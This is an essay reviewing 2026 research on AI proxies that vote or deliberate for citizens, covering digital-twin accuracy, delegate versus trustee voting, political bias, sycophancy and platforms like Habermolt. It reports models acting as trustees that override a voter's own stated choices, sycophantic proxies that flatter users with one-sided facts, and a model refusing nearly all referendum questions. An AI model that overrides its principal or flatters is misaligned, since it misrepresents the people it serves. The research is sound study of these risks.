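The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, with an average correlation of 0.20 between their answers and people's, compared with about 0.15 for demographics alone. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographics might lead to a prediction of 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. Telling people apart was harder on political questions. Other models,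 including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem, and the best correlation from any version was 0.23.

Some of the shortfall may come from noise in people's own answers, which limits how well any twin can match them, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). The two projects also differed in how closely their tests matched the data used to build the proxies. More than half of the questions behind the Twin-2K-500 twins were about personality, and many others tested reasoning or economic preferences, so they often had little connection to the new studies. In Park and colleagues' project, the interviews gave the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and some basis for inferring it in another four in ten.

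Most plausibly, a twin needs information close to the decision it has to make, and a long profile about other things can't replace it. This fits with *Habermolt*, where proxies wrote opinions more similar to one another when they relied on general profiles than when they first interviewed the person about the topic. A proxy voting on a housing bill should probably ask its principal about housing first, which saves the principal less time than promised in the original proposals for AI proxies.

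### Twins of political parties

Gudiño-Rosero has since worked with Yang and Helbing on twins of six Swiss parties. A party is harder to represent than a person because its members disagree, but politicians leave a long public record. For each of 138 lawmakers, an LLM turned votes, speeches and documents from 2003 to 2023 into a network that links policies to the lawmaker's position, the source documents and the people affected. An agent uses this network to write the lawmaker's position on a new proposal. A party-level agent then drafts a joint statement and revises it over five rounds of feedback from the lawmakers' agents.

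The researchers compared these statements with the parties' own press releases on 12 proposals put to a popular vote. They grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by voting record and measured the share of factions that each text represented. The generated statements represented a clearly larger share for the Social Democrats on 10 of 12 proposals, for the Greens on 9 of 12, and for the Centre and the Liberals on 9 of 10 each. They did so less often for the right-wing Swiss People's Party (7 of 11) and the Evangelical People's Party (3 of 7).

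This comparison is biased towards the generated statements because the agents that judged how well each text represented their lawmakers had also given the feedback that shaped the statements. The press releases were not shaped by that feedback, and parties write them to persuade voters rather than to describe internal disagreements.

It is also unclear how well the agents reflected their lawmakers' views. The correlation between the agents' ratings of press releases and ratings based on what lawmakers said about the proposals was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. When the fit is this poor, a good score for the party means little. To explain the gap between the parties, Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative views may vary more, or that left-wing politicians more often say outright what they want done. The models' training data could be another cause.

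### How uneven errors can reverse a vote

If proxies are right 80% of the time, their errors cancel out in a large electorate only when they mistake about as many supporters for opponents as opponents for supporters.

Suppose 520 of 1,000 citizens favour a measure and 480 oppose it. Their proxies vote correctly for 75% of supporters and 85% of opponents. The measure gets 390 votes from supporters' proxies and 72 mistaken votes from opponents' proxies. It fails with 462 votes, even though the proxies voted correctly for about 80% of citizens. With the two rates swapped, overall accuracy is still about 80%, but the measure gets 562 votes and passes.

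| Accuracy for supporters | Accuracy for opponents | Correct votes in favour | Wrong votes in favour | Total in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | 390 | 72 | 462 |
| 80% | 80% | 416 | 96 | 512 |
| 85% | 75% | 442 | 120 | 562 |

In general, if *F* of *N* citizens are in favour, and the proxies are right for a share *a* of supporters and a share *b* of opponents, then:

recorded votes in favour = F × a + (N − F) × (1 − b)

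A larger electorate doesn't help, because the percentages stay the same. An overall accuracy figure is therefore very weak evidence of whether proxies would get a close vote right.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) found this pattern in real data. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model to predict how survey respondents had voted in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The predictions were right for about 85% of individuals, yet the predicted vote shares for some demographic groups were off by 10 percentage points or more. Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because the model made the same mistakes each time.

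Attempts to reduce errors for demographic groups had mixed results. Telling the model to be fair could double the error for a group. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut the largest error for a gender group by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama, but leaving out race raised the average error across groups by more than 40%. Neither omission made individual predictions less accurate. Studies that Qi and colleagues review found that simulated voters exaggerate demographic differences, which may be why a model can do better without some demographic details.

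Different models can err in opposite directions. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, used three models to predict 340 Americans' views on vaccines from six demographic facts about each person. Only 4% of the respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree, while GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree. All three models' errors were 1.4 to 2.7 times as large for Republicans as for Democrats. A simple statistical model using the same six facts usually did better than the language models. Huang and Lee also found that a more formal prompt could improve a model's agreement with individuals while making the overall distribution of answers less accurate, so developers have to check both.

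Simulated publics can also be wrong about which views go together. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, gave six LLMs demographic profiles and 100 survey questions, then checked whether each real respondent had a simulated one with similar answers overall. In the main tests, all six models did worse than a program that drew each answer separately from the real totals. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) finds that simulated publics are more polarised than real ones and less varied within each party. Such proxies are likely to be worst at representing people who don't fit their party's typical profile, such as a conservative who wants higher taxes.

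Much of this evidence concerns models that know only a person's demographics and perhaps their ideology. More information reduces the problem. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points when the twins had interviews and survey answers. The remaining gap was no larger than the gap in how consistently the groups themselves answered the same questions. The gaps by education and income also shrank. But Peng and colleagues' twins had hundreds of answers from each person and were still more accurate for people who were educated, well off or politically moderate.

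Even Park and colleagues' twins might be too inaccurate for a close vote. Across questions, their average answer differed from real people's average by 0.16 standard deviations. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, an error of that size is 8 percentage points, enough to reverse a result of 52% to 48%.

### Should governments use simulated citizens?

Governments might use such models to predict how people would respond to a policy without asking them. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, worry about accurate simulations as well as inaccurate ones. A good model of how immigrants behave could help a city design better services, but it could also help a hostile government plan deportations. Inaccurate simulations are hard to detect because officials only ever see the results of the policy they chose. The authors propose three preconditions:

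- Don't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. The historical data used to check them may itself reflect discrimination, so developers should also check them against what members of the group report.
- Don't simulate people without their participation. They should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and be able to contest the results.
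- Don't simulate without accountability. The official record should show who made each important choice, and whoever commissions a simulation shouldn't control its validation.

These conditions are demanding, and few ordinary opinion polls would meet the second. But people can refuse to answer a poll, whereas a government can simulate them without their knowledge. AI proxies come closer to meeting the second condition when the people they represent set them up and correct them, although those people may still have no say over which questions the proxies vote on.

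Independent validation seems the most practical of these demands, at least for proxies that vote. An outside body could ask a random sample of principals to vote for themselves, compare those votes with the ones their proxies cast, and publish the errors for each side and each group. If a large electorate had the percentages in the first row of the table above, a sample of 1,000 people would show the proxies undercounting support by about six points, give or take three.

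## Voting as the person would, or in the person's interest

An AI proxy may correctly predict how the person it represents would vote, but also have evidence that the vote would harm her. A delegate would cast that vote anyway, whereas a trustee would put her interests first. Most studies of digital twins and voting proxies grade them on how closely they match the person, which assumes that a proxy should be a delegate. Political theorists have debated for 250 years whether representatives should act as delegates or trustees.

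### Burke and the case for instructions

In *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke replied to a colleague who thought voters should be able to give their member of parliament binding instructions. Burke accepted that his constituents' wishes should carry great weight and that he should always put their interests before his own. But he believed he owed them his judgment as well as his hard work, and that he would betray them if he gave up that judgment in favour of their opinion.

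Burke argued that legislation requires reasoning, so it makes little sense for voters to settle a question before the discussion starts, perhaps three hundred miles from the people who will hear the arguments. This applies quite well to AI, since a model can read a 200-page bill that its principal never will. Burke also saw Parliament as an assembly of one nation, so he thought the member for Bristol shouldn't support something Bristol wanted if it was clearly bad for everyone else.

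The case for the delegate begins with Burke's concession that if government were purely a matter of will, the voters' will should win. Many political questions are at least partly matters of will. Expertise cannot settle how much a town should value quiet streets over cheap parking. A trustee also needs to be wise and honest, and Madison warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Voters' instructions limit the damage a bad representative can do.

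Pitkin thought both sides were partly right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that a representative must act in the principal's interest while staying responsive to the principal's wishes. The representative can act without instructions, but their actions should not seriously and persistently conflict with those wishes.

Rehfeld argued in 2009 that the dispute treats several separate questions as one, including whose good the representative pursues and whose judgment they rely on. Burke relied on his own judgment to pursue the good of the nation, whereas the AI trustees that researchers have tested rely on a model's judgment to pursue the good of a single voter.

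### An experiment with 100 invented voters

A developer has to decide whether the model should act as a delegate or a trustee. A delegate predicts how the person would vote and votes that way, while a trustee estimates how well the person's life would go if a proposal passed or failed and votes for the better outcome.

*From Delegates to Trustees*, by Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT, compared voting as a person would with voting in the person's interest. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Two larger models (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet) and two smaller ones (GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku), all since replaced by newer models, then voted on behalf of each person. They voted on ten contested policies, such as a higher minimum wage and stricter abortion laws, and on five topics with a fairly stable expert consensus: carbon emissions,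 genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. The researchers also recorded each model's default vote, its answer when the prompt described no voter.

For the trustee votes, the model scored the effect of "yes" and "no" on the person from 0 to 100, in the short term and in the long term. A formula combined the two scores:

U = α × u(short) + (1 − α) × u(long)

Here α is the weight, between 0 and 1, on the short term. Suppose "yes" scores 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, while "no" scores 60 and 50. "Yes" is worth 80 − 50α and "no" is worth 50 + 10α, so the trustee votes yes whenever α is below 0.5.

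In another version, the model scored six consecutive five-year periods, and the formula discounted the later ones:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

In this version, a higher α gives more weight to the future. If α is 1, all six periods count equally, and if it is 0.5, the last period counts 1/32 as much as the first.

On contested policies, trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted more like the model's default than delegates did. Agreement rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o, and by 11 to 13 points for the smaller models. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% among delegates to 92% among these trustees. Opposition to reducing immigration also rose, from about 70% to 88%, so the trustees weren't just more likely to say yes.

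Republican and lower-income profiles shifted most:

| Voter profiles | Delegate's agreement with the default | Long-term trustee's agreement with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Trustees also agreed with experts more often. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican profiles' agreement with the experts across the five topics rose from 68% to 87%. Fulay and colleagues therefore see a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions where experts agree but more biased ones where experts don't.

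These could be the same effect. The models' defaults almost always matched the expert view on the five consensus topics, so a trustee that fell back on its default would look well informed. To tell the difference, researchers would need to test issues where a model's default is wrong and careful reasoning about the person's interests would correct it.

### What the trustee overrode

Margaret, one of the imaginary voters, is a staunch Republican in poor health who helps to support her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a state pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored "yes" at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, against 50 and 40 for "no". "Yes" wins whatever the value of α, so the result doesn't depend on how the short and long term are weighted. In this role, the model replaced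 her view of what government should do with an estimate of what she would gain.

Maria, a Republican who cares for her elderly parents, is a better example of a conflict between short-term and long-term interests. Claude scored universal healthcare at 55 for her in the short term and 70 in the long term, and its absence at 75 and 50. These scores produce a "yes" vote only if the long term gets more than half the weight.

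People also vote for policies that cost them money because they think the policies are right. A trustee that maximises a voter's own well-being could vote against a tax that a rich voter supports. The prompts mentioned social and personal benefits as well as financial ones, but these leave out much of what people care about in politics. This is a reason to doubt that the scores measured even the voters' long-term interests as the voters themselves would understand them.

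Since the voters were imaginary, nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees' choices would have made them better off. Language models wrote the biographies, predicted the votes and scored the benefits, so a stereotype about Republicans could enter at every step. Margaret also could not say whether she minded being overruled, which is close to the central question on Pitkin's account. The expert consensus is also a poor substitute for a person's interests, because economists may be right that free trade benefits the country while a steelworker still loses by it.

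GPT-4o mini, the smallest model, sometimes voted inconsistently. As a trustee, it voted to raise tariffs in 97% of cases and to keep them low in 100%. Newer models would probably avoid this mistake, but the experiment needs repeating with them and with real people.

### What models favour by default

A model's default political views matter if trustees drift towards them, and most tests find that they lean left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 gave only the left-wing answer 80% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases, which is reasonable for a chatbot but not an option for a proxy that has to vote.

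Models' leftward lean on questionnaires may not carry over to real ballots. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire, and they agreed most with left-wing parties. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums. Gemini refused to answer almost all of them, and most of the other eight agreed more with centre and centre-right parties.

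Two of the models mainly voted against change. Grok voted yes in 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral in 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A trustee that fell back on either model's default would usually vote for the status quo, whoever its principal was. Mistral also gave the same answer in all four of Switzerland's national languages on only half of the referendums, so a citizen's vote could depend on which language she used.

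A model's default answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 questions that divide Americans by party. When the prompt didn't describe the person asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt began by saying that the person was a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when it said that the person was a progressive Democrat. When asked which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, so part of their left-wing lean may be sycophancy toward a questioner presumed to be an academic.

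This seems to conflict with Fulay and colleagues' results, in which models knew that a voter was a Republican and still moved her votes to the left. The results probably differ because the models were asked different questions. A model adapts to a conservative's politics when it gives her its opinion, but can set them aside when it estimates what would benefit her.

Delegates have these problems too, because a proxy that understands a person's views can still misrepresent her if it has a distorted picture of the options. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority warned voters not to ask chatbots for advice. The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) quotes the authority's finding that chatbots almost never mentioned some parties, including the centre-right CDA, even when the user's views exactly matched that party's positions.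 For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (2026), Miyazaki and Hall gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 election. The models' recommendations depended far more on policy views than on demographics, as a delegate's should, but left-leaning views led all five to recommend the Communist Party. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes the results to which sources the models could access.

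### When a proxy flatters

Burke ended by telling the voters that they did not want a flatterer. AI researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied views at the expense of accuracy. A delegate can cast the vote its principal wants without flattering her, but it does flatter her if it tells her that her reasons are better than they are or leaves out facts that might change her mind. This is a particular danger for proxies that learn about people by talking to them, because the conversation can strengthen the opinions the proxy is supposed to record.

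A sycophantic model can also guess a user's views from the kind of voter they are. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas. Some prompts included the user's opinion, and others gave only a voter type, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". How far a model moved towards stated opinions did not predict how far it moved in response to these labels. Developers should test for the two separately, because a delegate is supposed to follow a person's stated opinions, but if it follows a label it represents a stereotype instead of the person.

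Evidence on how flattery affects people is mixed. In three experiments with 3,285 people, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that short conversations with flattering chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. Participants thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so a principal's satisfaction with her proxy is weak evidence that it has been honest with her.

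In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a study with more encouraging results, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants to make decisions about matters such as investments, charitable giving and public policy, some after talking to an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's existing leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the AI. A deliberately more flattering version weakened this effect, and participants found it less useful.

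Their explanation is that people learn something from the AI's information and correct for its flattery. That is plausible when the person decides for herself, but a proxy that votes without checking with her gives her no chance to correct for the flattery.

### Choosing the mode issue by issue

The strongest argument for a trustee is that people are sometimes misinformed, and a delegate will repeat their mistakes. One compromise is to let principals choose for each issue. Someone might want a delegate on abortion and a trustee on the technical standards for water pipes. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about everyday and work tasks, though not voting, and found that their willingness to delegate varied a lot by task. Participants often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final decision.

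Letting people choose whether an AI votes as they would or acts as a trustee, voting in their interest, respects their autonomy. But it helps least on the issues where a trustee would be most useful. For example, someone who wrongly believes that vaccines are dangerous is unlikely to choose a trustee for votes on vaccines.

It may work better to separate facts from values. Suppose two people oppose fluoride in the water supply. One thinks it does nothing for teeth, which is a factual mistake, and her proxy could reasonably show her the evidence. The other thinks the government shouldn't add anything to water without each person's consent. She may know all the evidence, and a trustee that overruled her would be imposing its own priorities. Fulay and colleagues connect trusteeship with Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of "extrapolated volition" (2004), under which an AI system would follow the values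 people would hold if they were better informed and had more time to think. But the model has to guess what those values would be, and it could easily substitute its own defaults.

People often have no settled view for an agent to follow or overrule. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a class in which 30 Stanford students trained agents to vote for them on shareholder proposals, with modest accuracy. On many issues the students weren't sure what they thought. One agent told its student that he wanted companies to be transparent but didn't want to constrain them. He had never stated this principle, but he recognised it as his own. At other times, the instructors write, using the agents felt more like "letting Claude do the thinking for us".

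A sensible proxy would vote as a delegate by default and use the trustee's calculation as a warning. When the two votes differ, it would explain why and ask the principal to decide. A GPT-4o proxy would have had to ask about at least a fifth of votes on contested policies. Its case for changing her vote may only reflect the model's bias toward the other side, so the proxy should also give her the best argument for her original view.

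## AI proxies that deliberate in a person's place

An AI proxy that deliberates has to give reasons and respond to other people's, usually while the person it represents is doing something else. In 2026, two research teams built proxies that do this, though nobody had to act on the conclusions. Joseph Low, Oscar Duys and three co-authors released Habermolt as a public website and studied how people used it. Anthis and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, ran controlled experiments with what they call "pluralistic agents".

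### From an interview to a group decision

A proxy on Habermolt goes through seven steps:

1. Interview. The proxy chats with its principal, one question at a time, to learn what she values. People can also connect a proxy that they run themselves with separate software.
2. Memory. It saves what it learns in a text document, which it uses in every debate. The principal can read and edit this document.
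3. Joining. On a schedule that the principal sets, the proxy looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges that it knows her well enough. She may not even know that these debates exist. She can also send it to a particular debate, in which case it interviews her about the topic first.
4. Opinion. The proxy writes two to four sentences on her behalf. Its instructions tell it to state her position in the first sentence, to avoid words like "however", and to admit it if her profile gives no clear signal.
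5. Candidate statements. The proxy reads everyone's opinions and can propose a statement for the whole group to adopt.
6. Ranking. Every proxy ranks all the candidate statements, and a rule called the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs, picks the winner. When someone adds a statement later, the platform places it in the middle of each existing ranking and works out the winner again.
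7. Review. Each week, the principal gets an email about something her proxy did. A language model scores the proxy's recent actions for the risk that they misrepresent her, and the email leads with the riskiest. She can edit the text, ask the proxy to rewrite it, or withdraw it.

The debates have no rounds and normally no end date, so the winning statement can change at any time. By May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 debates, in which 159 proxies had produced 2,404 opinions. That is about 15 per proxy, more than most people would write themselves.

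The proxies on Habermolt read each other's texts but don't hold a conversation. Pluralistic agents talk in group chats. After a three-question interview, each proxy joins a chat with four other agents, and the Policy Writer agent redrafts the group's policy after every round.

Anthis and colleagues first asked such groups to write rules for "swarms" of AI agents. They ran 1,000 of these discussions with simulated principals, and every one ended at the earliest permitted point because the agents already agreed. The researchers then asked groups to divide a budget among four priorities, such as four ways of protecting people's privacy from AI companies and governments. More money for one priority means less for another, so it's harder to satisfy everyone.

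### Do proxies sound like the people they represent?

Most opinions on Habermolt seem to come from proxies that joined a debate on their own, and these opinions sound alike. The developers measured how similar in meaning the opinions in each debate were, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions that proxies wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is", although almost all of these proxies had a substantial profile to draw on.

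Proxies with longer profiles of their principals wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly closer to everyone else's. Proxies that people ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity is probably not a quirk of Habermolt's model. The most likely explanation is that a model with little specific information falls back on what language models usually write about a topic, and most of them write much the same thing.

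This evidence has two weaknesses. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the people who asked for one had probably picked subjects they cared about. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the principals do agree, which the developers could have learned only by asking them.

Participants in a study by Anthis and colleagues generally agreed that their proxy had represented them accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said. But this was an easier test than Habermolt's, because each proxy had just interviewed the person it represented about the exact question and only had to argue over four priorities.

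Both studies therefore support interviewing the principal about each topic first. But the interview can itself shape her opinion. Low and Duys's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the example of a parent considering a proposed social media ban for under-15s. She leans towards the ban if the proxy asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, and against it if the proxy asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Anthis and colleagues' script reduces this risk by opening every interview with the same question and the full list of priorities, but the model still chooses the follow-up questions.

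A proxy must also stay out of some debates. Habermolt lets each proxy decide which ones, and the similarity of the proxies' opinions suggests that they often join with too little information about their principals' views. Low and Duys want future proxies to recognise when they are guessing. Until they can, a simple rule would be to let a proxy join only debates on which it has interviewed its principal, though this would sacrifice much of the scale that makes proxies attractive.

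### What AI judges can establish

Habermolt's developers wanted it to produce group statements that people would recognise as their own and that a policymaker could act on. To test whether it did, they compared the winning statements from 10 debates with statements produced by nine other methods. They used two small language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, as judges.

For each proxy, a judge read the principal's profile and opinion and chose between the statement and a baseline that a single model had written from all the opinions. The judges also scored how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle, such as "We must prioritise ethical AI", to 5 for a text that reads like legislation.

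| How the statement came about | Preferred to the baseline (GPT judge) | Preferred to the baseline (Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge) | Actionability (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes the majority's position (baseline) | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Proxies write and rank statements (Habermolt) | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model writes the most specific position the majority supports | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

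Both judges rated Habermolt's own method the most representative of the ten. They also found its statements vague, giving them a score of 2, which means a direction without specifics. The developers conclude that there is a trade-off between representativeness and actionability. This fits the worry that the Habermas Machine produces bland statements because it maximises endorsement.

However, the size of the trade-off depended on which model was the judge. The specific statement lost to the baseline about three times out of four when GPT judged, which implies that being specific loses a lot of support. But it won 87% of the time when Claude judged, almost as often as Habermolt's statement, which implies that it loses very little. No person rated any of the statements, so the study can't show which judge was more accurate.

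An AI judge can easily check whether a statement fits a person's written profile, but it cannot detect errors in the profile and may poorly predict whether the person would accept the statement. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion on a question and rated how well a summary of other people's opinions represented their own. When general-purpose LLMs predicted these ratings, their scores correlated with the participants' at only about 0.30 to 0.35. A small model trained on human ratings agreed with the participants more closely than the LLMs.

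The wording of the judge's task matters too. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the prompt of an existing test. The original judge estimated whether a user would feel that a whole answer represented her view, while the new one looked for her view among several. The paper acknowledges that this changes what counts as representation in the test. A compromise statement could easily pass one version and fail the other.

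Simulated principals also rate policies generously, even those they had no part in. In the experiment on rules for AI swarms, they rated how well the final policy represented them from 1 to 5. On average, they gave 4.65 to their own group's policy and 3.97 to the policy of a group in which they had no proxy. The difference suggests that the proxies got some of their principals' wishes into the text.

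*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking AI judges against human assessments, especially for perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. This is particularly important for proxies, because the proxy and the judge are likely to misinterpret an unusual opinion in the same way. Habermolt's developers suggest adding a second step that makes the winning statement more specific. The people whose proxies ranked the original should then see the new version, since a rewrite can add commitments that nobody supported.

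### How instructions change a proxy's influence

Because a budget has a fixed total, Anthis and colleagues could measure which proxies got their way. They ran 5,947 discussions between proxies for simulated people. In each one, they randomly varied the proxies' instructions, the speaking order and the models the proxies ran on. They measured influence by how similar the group's final budget was to the one the simulated person wanted:

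similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the percentage the person wants for priority i, gᵢ is the percentage in the group's budget, and the sum covers all four priorities. Suppose she wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives each priority 25. The differences add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

Proxies gained influence when their principals told them to write longer messages, to cooperate less, or to argue for exact percentages. Speaking later in each round also increased their influence. It made no difference whether a proxy relied on logical arguments or on simple, emotional appeals. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence of the five models, and Mistral Large had the least.

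The researchers then ran another 6,000 discussions with Gemini models only, and reported the size of each effect:

| What changed | Gain in similarity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Having a proxy in the group at all | 6.2 |
| Arguing for the person's exact percentages | 2.5 |
| Arguing for exaggerated percentages | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Using the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |
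| Each extra 10 words per message | 0.36 |
| Each step down a 10-point scale of cooperativeness | 0.34 |

As the top row shows, a simulated person's preferred budget was 75.0% similar to the budget of her own group and 68.8% similar to those of groups in which she had no proxy. Having a proxy therefore added only 6.2 points. If the effect of length is constant, a proxy that writes 100 words per message gains 3.4 points over one that writes five, which is more than half the benefit of having a proxy at all.

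Exaggeration worked no better than accuracy, and in the first experiment it worked slightly worse. That is reassuring because it gave people no reason to misstate their preferences, at least in this crude way. The advantage of long messages is more worrying. It may come from the Policy Writer, which has more text from proxies that write more and has read the last speaker's message most recently.

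It may be fair for proxies to say more when they represent people with detailed and firm views, but the extra influence in this experiment came from randomly assigned instructions, not from how much anybody cared or knew. The researchers later asked human participants about people manipulating such a process, and 80% were moderately or extremely worried.

People could also gain influence by having better proxies or more of them. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines the term as differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents, or from differences in their quality and number. The clearest evidence with real people comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. For the same item, sellers with the stronger of two models got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.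 People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair as those with the stronger one did. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that buyers lost money in simulated negotiations when the seller had a stronger agent.

Aggressive instructions had no significant effect in Anthropic's market, unlike in the budget discussions. Stubbornness may work better in a group discussion because a Policy Writer has to take account of everyone in the room, while a buyer can refuse to deal with a pushy seller. The market was also much smaller than the budget experiments, perhaps too small to reveal a modest effect.

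*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists some proposed remedies for unequal agents, such as providing a baseline service to everyone or letting agents deal only with others of similar capability, but warns that the problem will not be easy to solve. A simpler remedy is available in a public consultation than in a market, because the organiser can give every participant the same model. The organiser can also limit message length and change the speaking order each round. Anthis and colleagues suggest a speaking budget, such as ten messages that a proxy can use at any point, but they have not tested one.

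Habermolt makes long messages less useful, because every proxy submits one ranking and all rankings count equally. But Low and Duys note that someone could sway the result by entering several proxies or making a single proxy more extreme. The platform would need to check that each proxy belongs to a different person before anyone relied on its results.

### What people thought of being represented

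In their preregistered study, Anthis and colleagues compared three ways of setting a budget. The 746 US participants tried all three in random order, each on a different topic:

- Taking part directly. The participant joined a group chat with the Policy Writer and four AI agents that played other people.
- Using a proxy. An agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the chat.
- Relying on a single AI. The Policy Writer interviewed the participant, added interviews with four simulated people, and wrote the budget alone.

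At the end, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for using a proxy, and 6.1 for relying on a single AI.

Anthis and colleagues report that proxies recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly. This figure comes from a separate questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, on which taking part directly scored 0.38 standard deviations above the single AI and using a proxy scored 0.26 above it (0.26 / 0.38 = 68%). The same calculation gives lower figures for the ratings, with 58% for the final ratings (or about 53% from the raw scores) and 40% for the ratings that people gave while the processes were running.

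Participants also rated fairness, answering questions such as whether the process had been free of bias and had upheld ethical standards. Taking part directly scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than the single AI, and proxies scored about 0.25 higher, recovering 82% of the gap. The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Being represented seemed about as fair to participants as taking part, although they enjoyed it less.

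The study's main limitation is that "direct discussion" meant one human among AI agents, so the score of 7.6 is weak evidence of how people would rate a discussion with their neighbours or in a citizens' assembly. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare a proxy with a discussion among humans, but they had to imagine the human discussion. The stakes were also low, because the budgets were exercises and nobody stood to lose a benefit or a job if their proxy argued badly.

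More accurate proxies might not make people much happier with being represented. When the researchers controlled for how accurately participants thought their proxy had represented them, the gap between using a proxy and taking part directly hardly changed. People may simply value having their own say. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Others were glad of the help, and one had struggled to keep up with the AI agents in the direct discussion.

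Another participant felt that their proxy "was steamrolled". *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) calls this kind of failure "capitulation", when an agent gives up its principal's position under pressure such as ultimatums or repetition. Participants with less cooperative proxies were keener on being represented, compared with taking part themselves. An assertive proxy pleases its principal and gains influence. Developers competing for users would therefore tend to make their proxies stubborn, and if they all did, there would be little deliberation left.

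### Correcting a proxy

Habermolt lets people change anything their proxy has written, but they rarely do. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a proxy hosted on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. Overall, 82% of opinions never changed. Proxies can update their opinions whenever they run, so they probably made some of the other changes themselves.

One possible reason is that the proxies were accurate and there was little to correct. Low and Duys suggest instead that people don't bother to check their proxy if the result won't change anything. Both could be true, and the data can't distinguish between them. In a binding vote, people would have more reason to check, though an active proxy would also give them more to read. This uncertainty makes it hard to treat a principal's silence as consent.

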